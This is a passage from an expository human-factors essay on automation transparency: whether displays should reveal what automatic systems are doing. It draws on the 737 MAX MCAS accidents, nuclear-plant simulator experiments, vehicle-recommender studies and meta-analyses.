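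Aviation has a similar problem. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) note in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that instruments and pilot training are so standardised that new displays must at first be additions to the old ones. Pilots also have less use for a display that helps them diagnose faults, since they usually reconfigure the aircraft, land and leave the diagnosis to mechanics. Designers in this field therefore tend to show the limits on movement. One display, for example, draws the aircraft's steepest sustainable climb against the terrain ahead.

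New reactors may be a better opportunity to put the model in the display. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, their operators may do little by hand and will have few physical cues, so they will depend entirely on how clearly displays show the plant's state.

### The missing intentions of the controller

Suppose the tank's inflow drops to 60 litres a minute while 80 still flow out. The level falls by a centimetre a minute, as the flows predict, and the bars match. The automatic controller may be lowering the level to a correct target that someone entered an hour ago, or it may be following a wrong target and be about to drain the tank. Neither case breaks a physical constraint, so a display that shows only the process looks the same in both.

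This objection is serious because it concerns what the method leaves out, which better sensors or graphics would not fix. When the MD-88 autopilot lost its instruction to level off, the aircraft's motion was still consistent with the laws of flight, so a display of those laws alone would not have revealed the problem.

Defenders can reply that a controller is part of the system, so its targets and limits belong in the analysis too. A research project listed by the Research Council of Norway takes this approach, proposing to extend ecological design to "transparent automation" because controllers that optimise or predict create new problems for the people working with them. Displays that show how the automation works need separate tests.

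Designers also have to decide how much of the controller's work to show. Van Paassen and colleagues observe that as automation takes over moment-to-moment control, those functions become less relevant to the operator's display, and designers can devote it to longer-term matters such as fuel and route. That is sensible while the automation works, but if it fails, the operator has to take over the functions that the designer left off the screen.

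## The view that good automation can stay out of sight

Leaving a function off the screen does no harm if the operator never has to take it over. Seeing-through design, which keeps users from noticing the automation, is based on this idea.

Skraaning and colleagues give electronic stability control in cars as an example of successful automation that stays out of sight. The system compares the driver's steering with the way the car is turning. If the car begins to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line. A driver can't do this with one brake pedal, and a skid develops too fast for anyone to read an explanation. Skraaning and colleagues credit the system with saving thousands of lives worldwide every year and see little technical reason to show drivers how it works.

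Another argument for hiding such functions is that operators have limited attention, and checking a reliable function distracts them from watching the road or the reactor. Teaching people about these functions may not help much, because, as Bainbridge pointed out, they forget what they don't use. Airliners already contain functions that pilots rarely have to think about. On the Boeing 737, for example, a computer adjusts how heavy the control column feels to suit the airspeed.

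This argument is a good one for some functions, but the record of stability control shows only that a function can be both valuable and unobtrusive. Skraaning and colleagues cite no comparison with a version that explains its actions to the driver. Stability control is also not completely hidden, since a dashboard light usually flashes when the system acts and warns the driver if the system has failed.

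### How much should an operator understand?

Skraaning and colleagues distinguish three degrees to which the operators of future nuclear plants might comprehend their automation:

- With full comprehension, operators have a deep understanding of its inner workings.
- With attainable comprehension, the workings stay opaque, but operators have the means to form a simplified account of why the automation acts as it does.
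- With minimal comprehension, the automation is invisible to them.

They compare these to a glass box, a translucent box and a black box. They find no established method for designing the translucent kind, and suggest borrowing from familiar partnerships such as a rider and a horse. A rider knows little about the horse's nervous system but can often tell when the horse is about to shy.

The stated purpose of the middle degree is partly to build trust, but a simple account can do that whether or not the automation is trustworthy.

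A control system can be a black box to its user for two reasons. Engineers may understand it completely but choose to hide its workings, or it may be too complex for anyone to explain, as with deep learning. In the first case, engineers can at least work out how the system might fail.

Skraaning and colleagues warn that disclosing everything about advanced automation will almost certainly overload operators. They cite a 2009 reactor-simulator experiment in which this happened. The warning is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much to show.

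### What MCAS did

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had a hidden function that contributed to two crashes. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains why Boeing added it. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position on the wing, which affected how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. Certification rules do not allow the control column to become lighter in the pilot's hands as a stall approaches. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

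Its solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

A cockpit scale shows the stabiliser's position in units of one degree, from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17, with 4 as neutral. Boeing originally limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees but later raised the limit to 2.5 for low speeds. At that limit, two activations without correction could take the stabiliser from neutral to fully nose-down.

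Pilots could interrupt MCAS and tilt the stabiliser back, or "trim" it, with a thumb switch. But using the switch also reset MCAS, so it started again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after they released the switch. If a pilot never touched the switch, MCAS would activate only once. The designers had assumed that pilots would always trim all the way back, but a pilot who trimmed only part of the way ended up further nose-down after each activation.

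Pulling back on the column, the natural reaction to a falling nose, did not stop MCAS either. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, trace this to a switch under the cockpit floor. If the autopilot tilts the stabiliser nose-down by mistake, pulling back trips the switch and stops the movement. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back could therefore have two results, and a pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabiliser could not predict which would follow. Barshi and colleagues class this as a mode error, a problem familiar from earlier aircraft. They argue that a formal model of the kind Degani helped develop could have exposed it during design.

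### One sensor and an assumption about pilots

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose and two flight control computers. On any one flight, only one computer ran MCAS, and it read only the sensor on its own side. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed a large error in one of them.

Boeing could use a single sensor because it had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to KNKT, a "major" failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while the limit for a "hazardous" one is once in 10 million. The lower rating also meant Boeing did not have to analyze in detail how single faults could lead to disaster.

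KNKT put the sensor's failure rate on the MAX at about one in a million hours, which would meet the first limit but not the second. That estimate rests on a single failure in a young fleet. Boeing counted 25 stall warnings, mostly from faulty sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours across all 737s, or about one in 10 million. The sensor was therefore not unusually prone to failure, and the weak point was Boeing's assumption about what would happen after it failed.

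Boeing expected pilots to notice the unwanted movement, begin to respond within three seconds and trim away the force on the column. If necessary, they could cut power to the stabiliser's motor, as they had learned to do for a "runaway stabiliser", one that keeps moving on its own. These assumptions followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing had pilots test the failure in a simulator. But the test moved the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees and did not include repeated activations or the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct each with trim.

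Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, according to the US House transport committee's final report of September 2020.

### What Boeing told pilots

Before the first accident, neither the flight manual nor the training for pilots moving to the MAX mentioned MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving it out in 2016, and the FAA agreed. According to KNKT, Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background without crew input, that pilots were unlikely to encounter it in normal flight, and that an existing procedure would deal with a failure. This reasoning resembled the general argument for keeping automation out of sight. A regulation also directed manufacturers to keep manuals free of information about things the crew could not control, unless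 it directly concerned airworthiness.

Boeing also had a commercial motive. Skraaning and colleagues quote a warning, from Boeing meeting minutes obtained by the House committee, that presenting MCAS as new might have "a greater certification and training impact". They also report that Boeing once considered a light to show that MCAS had failed, but later combined it with the failure light for a related system.

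Many pilots also lacked an alert that Boeing had intended to be standard, an "AOA DISAGREE" message for when the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more. By mistake, the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

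### Three flights with the same problem

Crews met a false MCAS activation on three flights. The first two were consecutive flights of the same aircraft.

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Had the crew heard of MCAS? | No | No | Reportedly yes |
| MCAS activations | 12 before the crew cut power to the motor | More than 20 | 4, one of them with the power cut |
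| Time from first activation to cutting power | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Never | About 38 seconds |
| Outcome | Landed safely | All 189 people died | All 157 people died |

On Lion Air 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake loudly to warn of a stall, and it kept shaking for almost the whole flight. The crew also received warnings that the left and right airspeeds disagreed, that the altitudes disagreed, and about the feel of the controls. The faulty sensor had caused all of these warnings, but no message identified it as the cause.

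The crew then retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to act. The captain extended them again and MCAS stopped, but the flaps later went back up. According to Barshi and colleagues, the aircraft could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed extended.

For the next five minutes the captain trimmed the stabiliser back after each activation and kept the aircraft under control, but did not tell the first officer, who was searching a checklist. When the captain handed over the controls, the stabiliser was at 5.4 units. The first officer made only short corrections, and within 50 seconds the stabiliser had moved to 0.3. By then the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was diving towards the sea.

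After this accident, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that directed pilots to the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) shows how that procedure worked on the third flight. Just after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor read about 15. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected, MCAS pushed the stabiliser down to 2.1 units. The first officer soon suggested cutting power to the stabiliser motor, and the captain agreed.

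Cutting power to the trim motor stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser at 2.3 units. The engines were still near takeoff power, and the aircraft passed its maximum speed of 340 knots. The first officer tried to move the stabiliser by hand with the trim wheel and reported that it was not working, probably because the air loads on the tail were too great. Over the next two and a half minutes, the pilots applied an average force of 94 pounds to the column. They then apparently restored power to the motor and trimmed nose-up twice, very briefly. MCAS activated again about five seconds later, and the recordings ended 23 seconds after that.

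The two crashes killed 346 people.

### Was hiding MCAS the mistake?

One reading is that the accidents discredit hidden automation. KNKT believes that knowing about MCAS would have improved the Lion Air crew's chances, and Barshi and colleagues suggest displaying the active mode prominently or educating pilots better. The times in the table fit this reading, since the crew that had heard of MCAS cut the power almost six times as fast as the crew that worked out what to do without knowing about it. But these were only two crews, and they differed in other ways. On Lion Air 043, for instance, an engineer had told the captain about a newly replaced sensor, and another pilot was on board to help.

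The outcomes fit less well, because the Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and died, while the crew of Lion Air 043 survived without knowing about it. The Ethiopian crew knew how to stop MCAS, but by the time they did, the aircraft was badly out of trim and accelerating.

Investigators disagree about whether the crew could still have recovered. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the Ethiopian conclusion that recovery was not achievable without a suitable procedure or training. The US National Transportation Safety Board objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, a criticism that NTSB (2023) repeats. Trimming for longer before cutting power to the electric trim would probably have helped, as would reducing thrust. But a design that requires a crew to do this correctly within a minute, while a stall warning shakes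 the controls, leaves very little room for error.

Skraaning and colleagues favour reading the MCAS case as a caution against seeing-through design rather than a refutation of it. They speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had compared several sensors, maintenance had been more reliable and other cockpit warnings had not obscured the problem. Stability control in cars supports their view, since drivers manage well without knowing how it works.

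The second reading is more convincing, but it weakens the argument from overload. Although Boeing hid the function, the pilots still saw the effects of the failure. They got many symptoms instead of one message about a faulty sensor, so telling them the cause might have given them less to read in this case.

### When a function may stay hidden

"Reliable enough" is too vague a test, because Boeing thought MCAS passed it. A stricter one follows from asking who deals with a failure:

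1. Any function can fail, and then either the equipment has to limit the harm or a person does.
2. A person who has to limit it must notice the failure, choose the right response and carry it out in time.
3. For that, the person needs a recognisable sign of the failure and knowledge of what to do about it. A function that supplies both is no longer fully hidden.
4. A function may therefore stay hidden only if its safety case, the argument that it is safe enough to use, never relies on the operator to diagnose it.

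MCAS failed this test. Boeing left it out of the manual, reasoning that pilots had no part in operating it, even though the company's rating of an MCAS failure as only "major" assumed that pilots would correct it.

The pilots had a diagnosis to make, though Boeing could reply that they only had to recognise a runaway stabiliser and respond as they would to any other. That defence would be fair if the symptom were unmistakable and the response worked whatever the cause. But a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped and started. A related system also moves the stabiliser in normal flight, so movement alone was not alarming, and the shaking column may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning.

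In a rough calculation, the accident rate depends heavily on how often crews are assumed to recover. Suppose a fleet flies 500,000 hours a year and a sensor failure triggers MCAS once every million hours. If crews recover 99 times out of 100, the fleet loses one aircraft every 200 years on average. If they recover one time in three, as on the three real flights, it loses one every three years. Three flights are too few to establish the rate, but designers who haven't tested their assumption under realistic conditions can't know which recovery rate is closer to the truth.

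Stability control comes much closer to passing. If it shuts down, the driver has an ordinary car and doesn't need to know why. The system must also detect its own faults, because braking the wrong wheel at speed would be as dangerous as MCAS. People also need to know when a function is lost if they should behave differently without it, as a driver should on an icy road.

A function hidden from operators should still be visible to mechanics. The crew of Lion Air 043 did not record in the maintenance log that the control column had shaken or that they had used the runaway-stabiliser procedure. There was no "AOA DISAGREE" message either, so the mechanics in Jakarta had little to point them to the angle-of-attack sensor before the aircraft's last flight.

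### What changed after the accidents

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. Later that year, Boeing announced that MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots would always be able to override it with the control column. This version comes close to meeting the condition for staying hidden, because the equipment detects a single bad sensor, and if that fails, the pilots' natural reaction still works.

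Pilots now learn about MCAS. When the FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training, revised procedures and a working "AOA DISAGREE" alert. These precautions were sensible because Boeing's confidence in the first version of MCAS had proved misplaced.

Certification has also changed. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond quickly to a failure should consider every alert the failure could set off. The US Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 calls for safety assessments of significant design changes to use realistic pilot response times. It also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an airliner's flight path without a crew command, including how those systems can fail. In August 2024 the FAA tightened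 its general rules on faults that can go undetected until a second fault makes them dangerous.

In December 2022 Congress added two requirements for the MAX itself, with deadlines that run from the certification of its largest model, the 737-10. One is a computed estimate of the angle of attack to check against the two sensors. The other is a way for pilots to switch off a false stall warning. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had no way to do this.

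## Does showing more of the automation improve performance?

The 737 MAX crews would probably have coped better if the cockpit had shown them what was moving the stabiliser. We can't learn from accidents whether operators usually do better when a display shows them more, but we can from experiments that give people the same automation with and without the extra information. The extra information mostly helps when the automation does a small job or offers advice, but the results are much less favourable when it takes over a whole task.

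### Making small automatic devices visible

A nuclear plant contains many automatic devices that each do one narrow job. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe five kinds in a simulated plant:

- Interlocks block certain actions when safety is at stake.
- Controllers regulate components, for example to hold a temperature or pressure steady.
- Limitations keep readings within set operating values.
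- Protections keep readings within values that are critical for safety.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

Crews can easily misread what devices such as interlocks do. Suppose an operator orders a valve to open, but an interlock blocks the command. If the display doesn't show the interlock, the operator may conclude that the valve is broken.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators. In the first two, the displays made these five kinds of device more visible, and the crews performed better.

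Skjerve, Strand and Saarni (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, described two experiments, probably the same ones, at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway. Licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction, using one of two interfaces. One interface showed the automation's activity explicitly, in graphics and words, and the other showed it only implicitly. The first experiment found no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but the researchers learned from it what to change in the display, and the second experiment found a clear effect.

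If these are the same experiments, the later assessment of the first is more favourable than the original one, and the second provides most of the evidence. Together they still support transparency, because the researchers corrected the design and tested it again, and the corrected design could also have failed.

### An agent that started up the reactor

The third experiment, in 2009, used much more ambitious automation. A software agent carried out the start-up procedure, taking the plant from cold to 50 percent reactor power. Skraaning and Jamieson did not find the benefit of transparency that they had found for the smaller devices.

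According to Jamieson's slides in Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011), the report of a Norwegian human factors meeting, dedicated displays showed the crews the agent's planned activities, its current step and any alarms. When a problem arose, the agent paused and held the plant as it was until an operator had dealt with the problem and pressed "Continue".

According to the slides, crews performed the overall task about as well with the agent as without it, but they were worse at detecting problems. Operators generally liked the design, and the displays increased their trust, which is worrying given the poorer detection. However, the slides link the poorer detection to working with the agent, not specifically to its displays, so they do not by themselves establish the claim by Skraaning and colleagues that transparency overloaded the operators.

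### Why the benefit may not have carried over

The researchers could have missed a modest benefit because, as Jamieson and Skraaning note, the experiment also varied the staffing of crews who ran more than one reactor, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios.

The displays also served different purposes. An operator whose valve won't open wants to know why, and a symbol for the interlock shows the reason. Operators supervising a start-up agent usually have no such specific question. The agent's display is one more thing to monitor, and in this experiment it was separate from the plant displays, so operators had to compare the two to check whether the agent was doing the right thing.

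Some of the trouble may have come from a lack of directability rather than a lack of information. Operators were unsure what to do when the agent paused, and they wanted more control over it, which a better view of the agent would not have given them.

The crews may also have been keeping track of the plant already, which would have left little for a display that helped them do so to add. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for episodes in which crews had fallen out of the loop, as might be expected of crews who had never worked with automation that took active control of a whole plant. They identified 17 probable episodes but, after experts had examined these, concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. This explanation doesn't easily account for the poorer detection in Jamieson's slides, though.

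The experiments do not show which explanation is right, because they were done years apart and differed in much more than the kind of automation. The contrast between small devices and agents is therefore still only a plausible hypothesis.

### The three levels of the SAT model

Many other experiments on transparency follow the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. The model divides what an agent can show into three levels, which roughly match the three parts of situation awareness. Suppose a program recommends sending a boat on a mission in preference to a drone:

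| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goals and intentions | Send the boat; early arrival matters most |
| 2 | The reasoning behind its advice | The boat is faster, because rain will slow the drone |
| 3 | The outcome it expects | The boat will arrive in 11 minutes and the drone in 13 |

The levels are cumulative, so a level 3 display also includes the first two. The model predicts that people will perform better as the level rises.

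Skraaning and colleagues found inconsistent evidence that showing more of the automation improves performance. In some experiments task performance rose as predicted, but in others it did not follow the expected trend from level to level. They also wanted experiments to include a control condition without the model's information, since comparing two levels cannot show whether either is better than leaving that information out.

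Their most serious criticism is that designers apply the levels inconsistently. Information that belongs to one level in the model can appear at another, or at two levels of the same display. Interfaces from the laboratory that devised the model also differ from one another. If one team's level 2 display resembles another team's level 3 display, averaging the results for level 3 makes little sense.

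This criticism weakens the model more than it does the individual experiments. A study can still show that a particular display helped, even if nobody agrees which level it belongs to. But designers then can't assume that a new display will help just because it reaches level 3.

### Judging advice about uncrewed vehicles

Some of the best evidence for transparency comes from laboratory tasks in which people choose vehicles for military missions. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong on three of every eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, but workload and response time did not.

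Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and others at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of similar experiments. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested 131 students on 200 missions each. Each mission offered two vehicles, which differed in how soon they would arrive, how easily others could spot them and how much fuel they would use. The importance of each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's figures.

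A program called the Recommender proposed one of two vehicles, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The advice was right 75 percent of the time. For half the missions, the display showed little more than how much weight the Recommender gave each quality. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each quality, with bar graphs of the scores and every adjustment the Recommender made for the conditions.

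The fuller display made errors visible. If the Recommender had overlooked the rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. Rejecting the advice after spotting any error was not a safe strategy, because some correct advice also contained errors too small to matter.

| Measure | With the fuller display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher | 0.34 |
| Correct rejection rate | No reliable difference | – |
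| Time to reach a correct decision | Shorter | 0.09 |
| Perceived workload | Lower | 0.07 |
| Trust | Higher | 0.05 |
| Perceived usability | Higher | 0.05 |

The effect sizes are partial eta squared, for which researchers usually treat 0.01 as small, 0.06 as medium and 0.14 as large. By this standard, the gain in the hit rate was very large, and the students also decided faster and with less effort. But they did not reject wrong advice more often, even though the screen showed the evidence against it.

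Half the students also saw the Recommender's confidence in each piece of advice, labeled "highly" (90 percent) or "somewhat" (60 percent) confident. Seeing this had no overall benefit and did not help them tell right advice from wrong. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of both and took longer to decide.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) found much the same pattern. The hit rate rose from 0.88 with medium transparency to 0.94 with high transparency, while correct rejections did not change reliably. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, greater transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues.

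These experiments are well suited to counting good and bad decisions because each student makes many of them. They provide less evidence about experienced operators. In the 2024 study, the students had only one task, which they learned from a 20-minute presentation and 20 practice missions.

### How accuracy can rise while bad advice gets through

The total number of correct decisions can hide how people respond to wrong advice. In a hypothetical set of 100 recommendations, 75 are right. A fuller display raises the hit rate from 0.80 to 0.88 but leaves the correct rejection rate at 0.60. Correct decisions rise from 75 to 81, while people still accept 10 of the 25 wrong recommendations.

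| | Simple display | Fuller display | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 | 66 | 75 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 81 | 75 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 10 | 25 |

People make six more correct decisions with the fuller display, all by accepting good recommendations they would otherwise have rejected. They accept ten bad recommendations with either display. With the simple display, they do no better overall than someone who accepts every recommendation, although they make different mistakes.

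Whether the fuller display is worth having depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If all errors are equally harmful, the display reduces harm by 24 percent, because errors fall from 25 to 19. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as harmful as refusing right advice, harm falls from 115 units to 109, or about 5 percent. The second assumption is often more realistic in safety-critical work.

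The example also explains a result that sounds contradictory. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found that the fuller display made people better at telling right advice from wrong and also more biased towards agreeing. They used two standard measures:

- Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F).
- Bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a more negative value means a stronger tendency to agree.

H is the hit rate, and F is the share of wrong advice that people accept. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In the example, F stays at 0.40 while H rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Sensitivity increases from 1.09 to 1.43, and bias moves from −0.29 to −0.46. A change in the hit rate alone can change both measures, so greater bias does not necessarily mean that people accepted more wrong advice.

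Loft's group suspects that people fail to use the explanation to catch errors because they do not study it closely enough. An explanation can also help some people catch an error while reassuring others. A graph with a missing rain symbol exposes the error to someone who compares it with the map, but its neat bars may make the advice look well founded to someone who only glances at it. If about as many people are reassured by the graph as are alerted to the error, the correct rejection rate will stay the same.

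*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. This would make sense if people used the information mainly to decide whether to agree with the recommendation, and seldom to work out their own answer.

### Letting people choose how much to see

People might study an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in two experiments with the vehicle task. In the first, 73 students completed 150 missions with advice that was right 80 percent of the time. They had the simple display for 50 missions and the fuller display for another 50, in random order. For the remaining 50, they chose which display to see.

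Across the two experiments, people chose the fuller display on 41 percent of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. Higher stakes did not change how often they chose it, although a wrong decision on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate.

More surprisingly, the fuller display did not improve accuracy even when everyone had to use it, though it did make decisions faster. The sample was not obviously too small, since the first experiment had a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the group expected from its earlier studies. The 2024 study gave students each display for 100 missions in a row, after instructions specific to that display, whereas the 2025 experiment mixed the two displays at random. People may need more consecutive missions with a display to learn how to use it, but neither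 study tested this.

Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled the results of their vehicle experiments to date. Overall, the fuller displays still improved accuracy, saved time, reduced perceived workload and increased trust. The benefit in this task is therefore probably real, but the 2025 result suggests it is less dependable than the 2024 study alone indicated.

### Army aviators with several tasks at once

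A US Army study had a much less favourable result. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, November 2025) tested 24 Army aviators on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer exercise in which they managed four tasks at once. The system estimated each aviator's workload and could take over part of the work.

The researchers varied whether the display was transparent, showing what the automation was doing and why, or opaque. They also varied whether the transfer of work to the automation was voluntary or forced. Each aviator completed one session with each of the four combinations.

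The transparent display increased workload, although the researchers had expected it to do the opposite. With the transparent display, aviators also managed their tasks less efficiently and monitored the system less well. With the opaque display, they understood the situation better and were better at predicting what would come next, and both effects were large (η² = 0.35 and 0.29). Voluntary transfers reliably increased trust, but transparency did not. Aviators were in the best state overall with the opaque display and voluntary transfers, and in the worst with the transparent display and forced transfers.

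This supports one part of the argument for hiding automation, that every extra display takes attention from something else. The students had one decision to make and an explanation directly relevant to it, whereas the aviators had four tasks and a display that explained a helper's behaviour. When the transfer was forced, the aviators had no decision to make about it, so the explanation could not help them decide.

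Competing tasks are probably not the whole explanation. The Australian group also gave operators other work during its vehicle task, and the fuller display still made their decisions more accurate, although the extra work still had a negative effect. What the display explains, and whether the operator can act on it, may matter as much as how busy the operator is.

Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with voluntary transfers and transparency on demand or in selected phases of a flight. The advice on voluntary transfers is better supported, because their experiment tested these directly but did not test transparency on demand. In the Australian experiments, people called up the fuller display more often for missions they found hard, but their decisions were no more accurate as a result. Vogl's exercise was also simplified, so a team that wants to hide the automation's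 reasoning in a real cockpit should first test how crews cope when the automation fails.

### Why the reviews disagree

Reviewers who combined many experiments have reached different conclusions. The table compares three reviews with the Australian group's analysis of its own work.

| Review | What it counted | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir | Findings on situation awareness, workload and performance in 17 controlled experiments | A generally beneficial trend, with variation between tasks and types of agent |
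| Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) | Effects on human performance, combined statistically | More accurate use of automation, without a cost in time or workload |
| Rajabiyazdi | The average effect on performance, combined statistically | No reliable average gain |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Their own vehicle experiments, pooled | Greater accuracy and trust, faster decisions and lower workload |

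*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a systematic review of experiments relevant to safety-critical work. This kind of review can report that most findings agree and describe where they differ, but it does not estimate the average size of the benefit, and it can give a small experiment as much weight as a large one.

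The other two reviews in the table are meta-analyses, which convert results to a common scale and average them. Rajabiyazdi works with Skraaning and Jamieson, who doubt that transparency helps with agents, while Wickens has argued that it can reduce the harm when automation fails. Both sides have a position to defend, so it matters how each chose and classified the experiments.

Reviewers disagree partly because they define "performance" differently. Bhaskara's review for Australia's defence research agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, lists response time separately from operator performance. If a display makes people more accurate but slower, a reviewer who counts speed will find a smaller gain than one who counts only accuracy. A reviewer who looks only at hit rates would find the largest gain, at least in the vehicle studies.

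An average can also hide differences between experiments. Suppose that transparency raises performance by 6 points in each of two experiments on advice and lowers it by 9 in one experiment with a busy crew. The average gain is 1 point, which is far from all three results, and with so few results so far apart, it would not be statistically reliable. Rajabiyazdi's finding is therefore compatible with a dependable benefit for advice, but it counts strongly against the claim that more transparency improves performance whatever the task.

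The Australian group's pooled analysis has the opposite weakness. Its experiments all used nearly the same task, so the results are easy to combine but may apply only to similar tasks. The analysis is probably the best guide for a designer choosing a display for people who judge one recommendation at a time, but it offers little help with an agent that starts up a reactor.

### A trial that could settle it

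A decisive trial would have the same licensed crews work with both small automatic devices and an agent that carries out procedures. Each crew would use each kind of automation with three displays: one without the extra information about the automation, one that shows this information on a separate screen, and one that places it among the plant readings.

The study would need scenarios in which everything works, scenarios in which the plant fails but the automation behaves correctly, and scenarios in which the automation itself goes wrong. The researchers would measure how soon crews noticed a problem, how often they overrode correct automation and how often they let incorrect automation continue. They should take these measures from the simulator's records rather than rely on scores from an expert who can see the display. They should also test beforehand what each operator knows about the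 automation, because a display may help only those who can interpret it.

The main obstacle is the number of crews. When each crew works under two conditions, the number needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a standardised difference d is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

For d = 0.43, the effect that the Australian group planned for, this gives about 42 crews, enough to test whether transparency helps with one kind of automation. Testing whether it helps more with small devices than with an agent requires comparing two differences, each with its own random error. If the errors are independent and the agent's display has no benefit, that takes about twice as many crews, or 85, whereas the simulator test of ecological displays had six.

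Studying unexpected failures requires even more crews. A crew that has seen the agent fail once will watch it more closely afterwards, so each crew can be truly surprised only once. No single plant has enough crews, but researchers could follow the same plan at several training simulators and combine the results.

The results would distinguish between the main explanations. If the benefit appeared for small devices but for neither version of the agent's display, the difference between devices and agents would be real. If it also appeared for the agent when its information was shown among the plant readings, the separate screen would probably explain the earlier lack of benefit. If crews interfered less with correct automation but let just as many of its errors pass, the pattern from the student experiments would hold for professionals.

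## Does training or the display explain pilots' automation surprises?

Airline pilots are a good group for separating the effects of a display from those of its user's knowledge, because researchers have tested both what pilots know about their automation and how they fly with it. Much of this work concerns the flight management system, which can control an aircraft's course and its climbs and descents. Pilots call the control of climbs and descents vertical navigation, or VNAV. They can also dial a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, into a separate panel instead of programming a whole route. Short labels on the main flight display show which modes are active.

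### What surprised pilots in service

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and more than 40 percent that it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are less informative than the incidents the pilots described.

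VNAV caused the largest group of problems. In 25 reports, pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not predict or explain what it did to stay on that path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded.

A further 54 reports concerned data entry. The airline's aircraft ran three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same instruction. A pilot who used the wrong format got the message "Invalid Entry", which did not show the right one. A better understanding of how the automation flies the aircraft would not have helped these pilots much.

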